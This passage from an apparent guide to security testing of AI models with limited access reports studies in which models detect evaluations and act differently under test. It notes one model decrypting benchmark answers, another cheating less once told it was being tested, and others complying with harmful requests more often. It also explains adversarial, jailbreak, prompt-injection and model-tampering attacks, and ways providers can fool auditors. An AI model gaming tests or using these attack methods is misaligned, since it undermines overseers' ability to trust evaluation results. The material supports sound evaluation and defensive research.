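For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in queries. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The assessor has not seen a single failure, but can expect that someone who tries 100,000 queries of this kind will find one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts. Repeating that query 180 times would then give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound.

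To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, then used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

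The probability of one specific answer doesn't count other wordings of the same instructions, so Jones and colleagues also tried a version that needs only the model's text output. They ran each query 100 times, or 500 when failures were very rare, and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate, and were right 75% of the time about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. This is the version most outsiders could use, because an interface that returns only the top five scores often omits the tokens of the bad answer. At the price above, 1,000 queries at 100 runs each would cost $3,000.

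An assessor should be careful about how far to extend the line. The experiments extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, and a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The forecast works because queries range gradually from ordinary to dangerous. But a model with a backdoor may show no sign of the hidden behaviour until the exact trigger appears, so a reassuring forecast is not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

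### Providers that treat the assessor differently

The calculations so far assume that the assessor gets the same answers as everyone else. A provider that knows which account belongs to the assessor could give it a safer model, stricter filters or hand-picked answers. Something similar reportedly happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what the regulators would have found.

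A provider needs to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of whether a system approves two groups of people at similar rates. With 200 people in each group, changing one answer moves the gap by half a percentage point, so a provider can hide a one-point gap by changing two of the 400 answers. A security test is at least as easy to falsify. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 queries will produce about three failures, and the provider can make the result clean by replacing those three answers.

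One defence is to plant queries whose true answers the assessor already knows, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. If the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ planted queries has a probability $q$ of going unnoticed, Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching the provider at

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

If the provider alters two answers in 400 and $q = 0.8$, five planted queries catch it 2% of the time and 50 catch it 18% of the time. The odds are low because the formula assumes that alterations fall on planted queries only by chance. In a security test, the assessor can do much better by planting prompts the model is known to fail, since a dishonest provider would have to change its answers to them.

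Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol in which the provider must answer a much larger set of questions in advance, and the auditor uses cryptography to read some of the answers without the provider learning which. In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small for a dataset where one group made up only 8% of the people. A regulator might be able to impose such a protocol. An ordinary customer probably couldn't, but can get some of the benefit by mixing test prompts into normal traffic.

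The provider might also behave honestly during the test and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that can swap in any model that gives the same answers to the questions already asked. If the type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, those answers reveal nothing about its answers to other questions, and the paper proves that no way of choosing questions then guards against the swap better than random sampling. That result is for yes-or-no classifiers and measures of fairness, but the same practical lesson applies here, which is that a retest needs new questions rather than a repeat of the old ones. The paper concludes that regulators should get more than query access. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) likewise concludes that queries can't reveal that a model's parameters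 were edited by hand, whereas access to both the training data and the code can. Even that access may not expose a developer who trained many versions and showed the auditor the most flattering one.

The clearest sign of special treatment is a difference between the assessor's declared account and an ordinary one. The assessor can open the second account through a colleague or another company, with its own payment details and network address and preferably with permission in the contract, and send the same prompts through both. If both accounts get the same treatment and the same number of queries, any failure is equally likely to occur on either. If five failures occur, the probability that all of them fall on the ordinary account is then only 1 in 32. Prompts that fail fairly often are best for this comparison, because rare failures take too long to accumulate. The two-sample test of Gao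 and colleagues can compare the accounts' answers even when nothing fails. A difference doesn't prove deceit, because the accounts might be on different service plans.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can distort results even when the provider is honest, and testing from a different account won't prevent it because the clues are in the prompt.

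*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using only their public interfaces. Each model saw 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. That report was based on a Neo Research study, which covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro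 according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may recognise it and behave the same anyway. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is much less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

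Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied at OpenAI made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially if the description was right and lowered it if wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of a single model, is consistent with this. Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its limits.

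These findings may be easier to reconcile than they look, because peralice's added line disclosed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour, which comes close to giving away the objective. In any case, an assessor can't assume that test results always understate the failure rate, and can't correct for test awareness by adding a standard margin to it.

Providers know more than outsiders about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, but they don't always publish the part that matters. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals during its automated behaviour tests and found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little or nothing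 about which way those choices went or how large the effect was. Customers can reasonably ask their provider for both.

The most visible sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark about testing in its written reasoning, if the interface shows it. The absence of such a remark proves little. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaviour, and found that most almost never mentioned a test, although some did recognise one. An assessor with access to the weights can also check whether the network internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this distinction in all six open-weight models it examined, using a simple classifier trained on their internal values.

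With text-only access, the assessor can use peralice's method of running each task twice, once with a line announcing the test and its purpose. If the line changes the failure rate, results from any test that the model recognises are suspect. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised this one without the line. To find out which, the assessor can show the model a mixture of test and real transcripts and ask it questions like those Li and colleagues used. The real transcripts should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that scores varied noticeably with the model that wrote the transcript.

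The most useful countermeasure is to make tests harder to recognise. Li and colleagues found that models identified many standard benchmarks as tests with high confidence. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Private tests built from real requests, with realistic files and tools, avoid much of this problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. An outsider can easily make this change, provided the real system prompt doesn't contain such instructions.

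If results still differ between tests, the assessor should change only one thing at a time. When identical prompts get different results on two accounts, the cause is how the provider serves those accounts. When a more realistic version of the same task gets a different result on the same account, the cause is more likely to be the model, although a provider's filter that detects well-known test prompts would have the same effect.

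Unlike test queries, real traffic does not need to be disguised. A service with a million requests a day collects three million in three days, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if an automatic check finds no failures and rarely misses any. Any failure found this way has already reached a real user, so checking live traffic can supplement the tests before launch but not replace them.

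## Testing resistance to hostile inputs with limited access

Attackers adapt, so the assessor has to search for failures as well as count them. The search method depends on whether the assessor can see the model's weights, its scores or only its final output.

Researchers developed most of these methods on classifiers, programs that sort images, emails or software into categories. The attacker looks for an adversarial example, an input with a small change that makes the classifier choose the wrong category. For example, a person would still recognize the cat in an altered photo, and altered malware would still work.

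### Attacking a two-pixel image

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$. The classifier computes

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$$

and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.3, so it is a cat. The attacker wants "dog", but may change each pixel by at most 0.15 so that nobody notices.

An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Here it is (2, −1), so she should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. Using the whole 0.15 on both gives (0.45, 0.55), which scores −0.15 and comes out as a dog. In general, with $\varepsilon$ as the limit on the change, this step is

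$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

In a real network the gradient differs from point to point, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one. The attacker does all this on their own copy of the model.

An evaluator who can see a model's scores but not its weights can still estimate the gradient. If brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.30 to 0.32, the estimated gradient for that pixel is 0.02 divided by 0.01, or 2. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step of the attack. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once, in random directions or random patches, and keep the changes that help the attack. NIST reports that recent attacks without weight access typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

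If the interface returns only the label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary, where the label changes from "cat" to "dog". *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that need no weights, describes one such attack, HopSkipJump. The attacker adds random noise until the label changes, say at (0.2, 0.2). She then tries points between this image and the original, halving the gap each time, until she finds the crossing at (0.4, 0.3). The first pixel has now changed by 0.2, which is over the limit, so she sends small random variations of the crossing point and notes which are labelled "dog". From these she works out which way the boundary runs, and she can follow it to (0.5, 0.5), where each pixel has changed by only 0.1. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which introduced the method, measured how small the change had become after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

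A transfer attack requires no access to the target until the last step. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar images, uses its gradients to create an adversarial image, and sends that image to the target. If the surrogate's score also rises with a brighter first pixel and a darker second one, the attacker produces the same altered image as before, and it fools the target. If the surrogate's score instead rises with the brightness of both pixels, the attacker darkens both, and the target's score falls only to 0.15, so it still classifies the image as a cat. Suya and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which refine a surrogate's adversarial example by querying the target, or use the target's answers to make the surrogate match it more closely.

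### Evidence from real classifiers

Gradients are usually the best tool for finding hostile image inputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that many attacks without weight access are indirect versions of gradient attacks, using queries to estimate what could be computed directly from the weights.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 attacks that need no access to model weights against eight defences for image classifiers. Even the most advanced attacks had limited success against models with simple adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attack examples. An assessor limited to such attacks would therefore have trouble telling a strong model from a middling one. Models built to withstand strong gradient attacks also resisted the weaker attacks better, so a good result in tests with weight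 access is some evidence that a model will resist attackers without it. It is much less safe to infer resistance to attackers who have the weights from tests done without them.

Even with access to the weights, tests that rely on gradients alone can miss weaknesses, because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the weakness. NIST describes an attack that broke several such defences. AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers, therefore runs several different attacks, including Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) adds that the result also depends on how large a change to the input the test allows, so testing at a single limit can mislead.

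Malware is harder to alter than a picture because the program still has to run. NIST warns that methods designed for images often produce impossible files or network traffic, and an assessor who counted those as successes would overstate the model's weakness. Real attackers may not use optimisation. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A test set should include such tricks.

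### What changes for language models

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly, as they could a pixel. They can use a gradient to choose which token to replace, but they then have to test the replacement, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They are also slow. The best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 256,000 evaluations to produce 20 tokens, with 512 candidates at each of 500 steps.

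In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read, hoping that it will follow them. Neither attack has to keep changes to the input small, so the attacker can use fluent, persuasive text written by another language model. An automated attacker needs only text access to the target, because it works by repeatedly proposing an input, reading the reply and revising the input.

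| Family | Access needed | Typical queries to the target | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | One to confirm; up to hundreds of thousands of evaluations on a local copy | Small on images unless a defence hides the gradient; can be far too low on text |
| Score-based | Scores | Up to about 1,000 on images; often under 200 on text | Too low, especially if the interface returns only a few scores |
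| Decision-based, including automated attackers | Final output | 1,000 to 20,000 on images; from a handful to several hundred on text | Too low if the budget is small or the attacker is weak |
| Transfer | A surrogate | One per attempt | Too low, often by a lot, if the surrogate is unlike the target |

"Too low" here means that the measured success rate falls short of what the best attacker could achieve.

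### What altering the model reveals

With weight access, the assessor can also change the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much this adds to an evaluation. They made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Adding a public model gave them 65 to test. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six tampering attacks, which altered the model's internal values, removed some of its weights or fine-tuned it briefly.

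The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
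| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

After representation rerouting, fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples brought back most of the suppressed knowledge. An assessor who saw only the input attacks would have concluded that this knowledge was gone. Tamper attack resistance held up much better, but it left the model barely able to converse.

For an open-weight model, these results measure the danger directly, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. Users of a hosted model can normally change only the input, so evaluators need to know whether tampering predicts how well a new input attack would work. Che and colleagues found that the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tested an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never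 seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a new input attack could achieve, though the estimate is sometimes too low.

The estimate can also be far too high for a hosted model, as the gap between 28% and 66% suggests. Milder tampering (removing weights, or fine-tuning on harmless text) was better at showing which models were weaker than others, because its results rose and fell with those of the Institute's attack. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any input attack, including tampering among the four raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. Input attacks alone accounted for about 59% of the variation between models and the mixture for about 69%, which is a useful but modest improvement.

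Two of the study's five input attacks used gradients, which require more access than most outsiders have, so the results do not directly compare outsiders with insiders. All 65 models also derive from one small model. A smaller trial with nine other versions, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply, gave similar results on the strength of fine-tuning, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation with input attacks.

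### When text is enough

An attack with limited access to a model can succeed more often than one with full access. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model acting as an agent with tools such as email and banking, across 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GCG, a gradient-based attack with full access to the weights, succeeded 24.1% of the time. An automated attacker that saw only the agent's replies and tool calls succeeded 45.2% of the time and used much less computing time on the target. Replacing GCG's gradients with random choices left its performance about the same or slightly better.

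GPT-5, a far more capable model than the target, wrote the text-only attacks, so the comparison reflects the attacker's capability as well as its access. With the smaller GPT-5 mini as the attacker, the success rate for attacks that had to work across many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG. For attacks tailored to a single task, GPT-5 mini still beat GCG, by 36.6% to 23.0%. A text-only result therefore means little unless the report names the attacker model, and an assessor who chooses a cheaper attacker may make the target look much more secure.

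Access to a model's log-probabilities doesn't always help a search for hostile inputs. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that uses only the target's text replies and compares it with searches guided by log-probabilities.

| Target | Type of attack | With log-probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection | 76.8% | 75.0% |
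| GPT-4o mini | Prompt injection | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt injection | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Jailbreak | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Jailbreak | 56% | 98% |

There were 56 test cases for prompt injection, so the gap for GPT-4o is a single case. The large gap for GPT-4.1 mini may have arisen because the score-guided attack pushed directly for an agreeable opening, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues suspect triggered the model's defences. The jailbreaks needed an average of 5 to 79 queries, depending on the model. The rates will be different for current models, but there is no obvious reason why hiding the scores would protect them any better than these older ones.

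Suya and colleagues had found something similar with images. Their new attack for interfaces that return the top few scores was the best of its kind, but it fell short of attacks that use only the label. They attributed this partly to researchers having worked much harder on the label-only case. So the strength of a test depends on how mature the attack method is, as well as on how much access the tester has.

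Transferring attacks between language models is a weaker substitute. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Between 22% and 36% of them worked on larger Qwen models, but fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.7% of the attacks designed to work across tasks succeeded. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were transferred from open models. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but a failed transfer between model families is now weak evidence that a model is secure. If the hosted model is derived from an open-weight one, attacks transferred from that model are a much stronger test.

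Transfer works better against models that read images, especially when combined with queries. Zhang, Ding and colleagues fooled Claude Opus 4 on 26% of images with queries alone, 32% with transfer alone, and 65% when they refined the transferred images with queries.

Automated attackers have continued to improve. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacker on the target's responses. Within 20 queries, it cut a classifier's accuracy to 2% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Against models that generate text, it beat a strong rival method in four of six settings. *Heads of Security* (2026) automated attacks that have access to the model's weights, using a research loop to adapt an existing gradient attack to a particular defence against prompt injection. The unmodified attack had understated the models' vulnerability and ranked two of them differently.

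That study also shows why access to the weights can yield little evidence about a large model. To attack Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers raised the computing budget for each attack fiftyfold and could still run only 20 test cases. The attack succeeded on 12 of them against the undefended model, and on 6 and 7 against two defended versions. A difference of one case is too small to show which defence is better. An assessor with the weights of a very large model and an ordinary budget may learn more from a few thousand text-only attacks.

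Access to a model's weights is still useful. Casper and colleagues note that gradient attacks tend to find unintelligible strings that no person or language model would write, while text-only attacks find fluent ones. An assessor limited to text would probably miss the unintelligible strings entirely.

### The bare model and the deployed system

When a hosted service refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. Casper and colleagues count this among the limits of query-only audits, because the auditor can't study the filter separately. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, so they want evaluators to be able to switch them off.

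*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of up to 500 rounds that tried to make chat models disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model itself to protect the information eventually failed, while output filtering prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter works against that attacker, but filtering may be less effective against harmful advice, which is probably harder to recognise than a leak of particular information.

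Filters also have drawbacks that an attack test won't reveal. Hong, Wu and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025, revised 2026). A simple output filter greatly reduced harmful answers but made the models much less useful for ordinary requests. In some cases, adding a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They also point out that checking the output can't undo an action the model has already taken with a tool. An attack that makes an agent send an email still succeeds even if a filter then deletes the agent's closing message to the user.

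| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system fails | An attacker can do this now | Whether to fix the model, the filter or both |
| The deployed system passes; nobody tested the bare model | This configuration resisted these attacks | Whether the model would have resisted without the filter |
| The bare model fails; the deployed system passes | The service depends on its filter | What happens if someone gets past the filter or steals the weights |
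| Both pass | The model resists these attacks even without help | Attacks that the assessor did not try |

Which result matters more depends on how the attacker reaches the model. If she can download the weights, she will run the model without the filter, so the provider's results with the filter on are nearly irrelevant to what she can do. A company that runs the same model behind its own filter should still test the whole system, because outsiders can reach the model only through that filter.

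### Choosing tests and recognising a weak one

An assessor with text-only access should put most of the effort into an automated attacker that uses a capable model and adapts to the target's replies. Skilled people should also try to break the target. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which over 500 participants broke every defence they were given, while a fixed set of known attacks broke none in the same comparison. Transfer attacks take little extra work, especially if the assessor has found a likely base model.

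An assessor who can see the model's scores can also use them to guide the search for attacks and to look for near misses. The assessor should still run the text-only attacks, as the result for GPT-4.1 mini shows.

An assessor with weight access should run all of these, plus gradient attacks and brief fine-tuning. Keeping the text-only results separate is useful because the difference between them and the other results gives some idea of how much a text-only test of a similar hosted model would miss. If the provider of a hosted model offers fine-tuning as a service, the assessor may be able to run the fine-tuning test without seeing the weights.

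A low attack success rate may be misleading if the test used only published attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that relied on careful prompting, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a standard set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones.

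An attack may fail because it is broken. An attack on an image classifier is faulty if it fails even when allowed to change every pixel without limit, since it could simply substitute a different picture. For a language model, the assessor can check the attack by running it on an undefended model known to be weak. Reading the attacker's outputs can also reveal faults. Before Hofer and colleagues adjusted their set-up, nearly half of the searches that used GPT-5 mini ended with the attacker refusing to write an attack or returning nothing, which an assessor might have mistaken for resistance by the target.

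An attack can also fail because the target model is not capable enough to follow it, which can make the model look safe. Hong, Wu and colleagues found that in 20.3% of cases, the small open-weight models in their study answered a plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer when an attack disguised it. The figure was 4.2% for the hosted models. Some of the disguised requests were too hard for the smaller models to follow. The assessor should therefore always test the plain request as well as the disguised one.

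Scoring can also count failed attacks as successes. When the language model judging attacks on Qwen3-4B predicted a success, it was right only 52% of the time. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem in their final figures by checking whether the email had been sent or the money transferred.

Finally, the report should include how the attacker's success rate changed with repeated attempts. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, only 4.7% of individual attempts against GPT-5 succeeded, but over four separate searches the attacker succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. In the 500-round campaigns, the strongest defences that relied on the model collapsed only after 247 to 277 rounds, so an assessor who stopped at 200 would have passed them.

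## Testing claims about the training data

Some security questions about a model depend on its training data, even though an assessor can attack the model without knowing what the provider trained it on. If the data included private text, such as customers' emails, the model may repeat it to strangers. If the data included questions from a published test, the model's score on that test may be too high, whether the test measures refusal or mathematics. An outsider may also have planted poisoned documents in a source that the provider collected. Providers often answer such concerns with a short assurance, such as that they used no customer data or excluded all test sets. The assessor then has to find out how far they can confirm or contradict that assurance by testing the model.

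### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for classifiers. One of the paper's datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where just learning that someone's record is in the data reveals something private.

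The test works because training makes a model assign higher probability to the texts it sees. For a language model, the assessor begins by scoring the text, usually by its average log-probability per token:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose an email scores −2.1 on the model being assessed. That score means little by itself, because a formulaic email would score well on any model. So the assessor also scores the email on a reference model, which should be as similar as possible to the assessed model but not trained on the email. If the email scores −2.4 on the reference model, the difference is 0.3.

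The assessor then needs a threshold. They can set one by computing the same difference for many similar texts that were definitely not in the data, and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate. If the threshold is 0.25, the test flags the email. To judge the test, the assessor also needs its true-positive rate, the share of training texts that exceed the threshold. If that rate were also 1%, the test would be no better than guessing.

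Many papers report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a fairly high AUC and still have a very low true-positive rate at the threshold that matters.

The calculation uses the probabilities of the email's own tokens. Anyone with the weights can compute these, but an interface that returns only the top five log-probabilities will often omit the email's next token. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) lists two attacks that use only generated text, so *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) overstated slightly when it said that all existing attacks on language models needed probabilities.

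With text-only access, the assessor can give the model the start of a document, sample many continuations and count the phrases that match the original. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) credits this approach to Hallinan and colleagues. The approach can require many samples. If the model gives each of the next 20 tokens an 80% chance, it will produce all 20 about once in 87 attempts. At 50% per token, it will do so about once in a million attempts.

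### How well it works on language models

Several early papers reported promising AUCs of about 0.8, but the researchers didn't know what was in the training data and had to guess, usually by date. WikiMIA, a widely used collection, treated Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-training texts. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a classifier that used only the words on each page and never queried a model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's supposed training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Simple classifiers of this kind beat the published attacks on all eight collections they examined. For one collection of scientific papers, checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later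 was enough. Meeus and colleagues found the same flaw in six datasets, so the published attacks may have been detecting a text's age rather than its use in training.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by using the Pythia models, whose training and held-out data are public and come from the same sources. They tried five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for nearly every type of text, with computer code the main exception. They attribute the low scores partly to the amount of training data, most of which a model trains on only about once, and partly to overlap between the training and held-out data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data.

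The attacks might have been too weak. The best ones compare the target with many reference models, and training even one large reference model is usually too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. In normal training conditions, their attack clearly beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7, and it scored only 0.553 on the largest model. The attack worked much better when training data was repeated, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

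*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where the difficulty lies. The experiment used the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of models whose data, training order and recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the data, and repeated a late stage of training. They used the institute's own model as the reference. It had seen the same data apart from the insertions, which made it a better reference than any real assessor would have.

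The main results are for 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so training on a document even once has a measurable effect. But the gain varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no method identified more than 1.6%.

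At these rates, a flag on a single document is almost worthless as evidence when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an assessor tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were used in training. The test correctly flags about eight of the 200 (3.8%) and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the others.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It caught 6% of papers when the model had seen one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though the last three figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. A customer record that appears once will therefore probably be hard to detect, while a famous novel copied all over the web should be much easier. After the model was later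 trained to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. Results improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect the attacks to become reliable on larger models. Banaei and colleagues point out that this benchmark does not match texts for difficulty, so some of the 0.68 may come from easy texts rather than from membership.

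Pooling documents makes detection much easier. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has many documents. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model. An assessor therefore has a much better chance of detecting that a provider used a whole customer database than that it used a single customer's data.

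However, the comparison texts have to be of the same kind as the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues tested sets of 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, using Stack Exchange posts for comparison. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because the model had been trained on other papers and had become better at predicting papers in general.

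### Why a positive result may not be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot know the false-positive rate of such a test on a commercial model. The rate they would need is the probability that the test flags the text when the provider has trained the model without it:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\text{the test flags } x\right]$$

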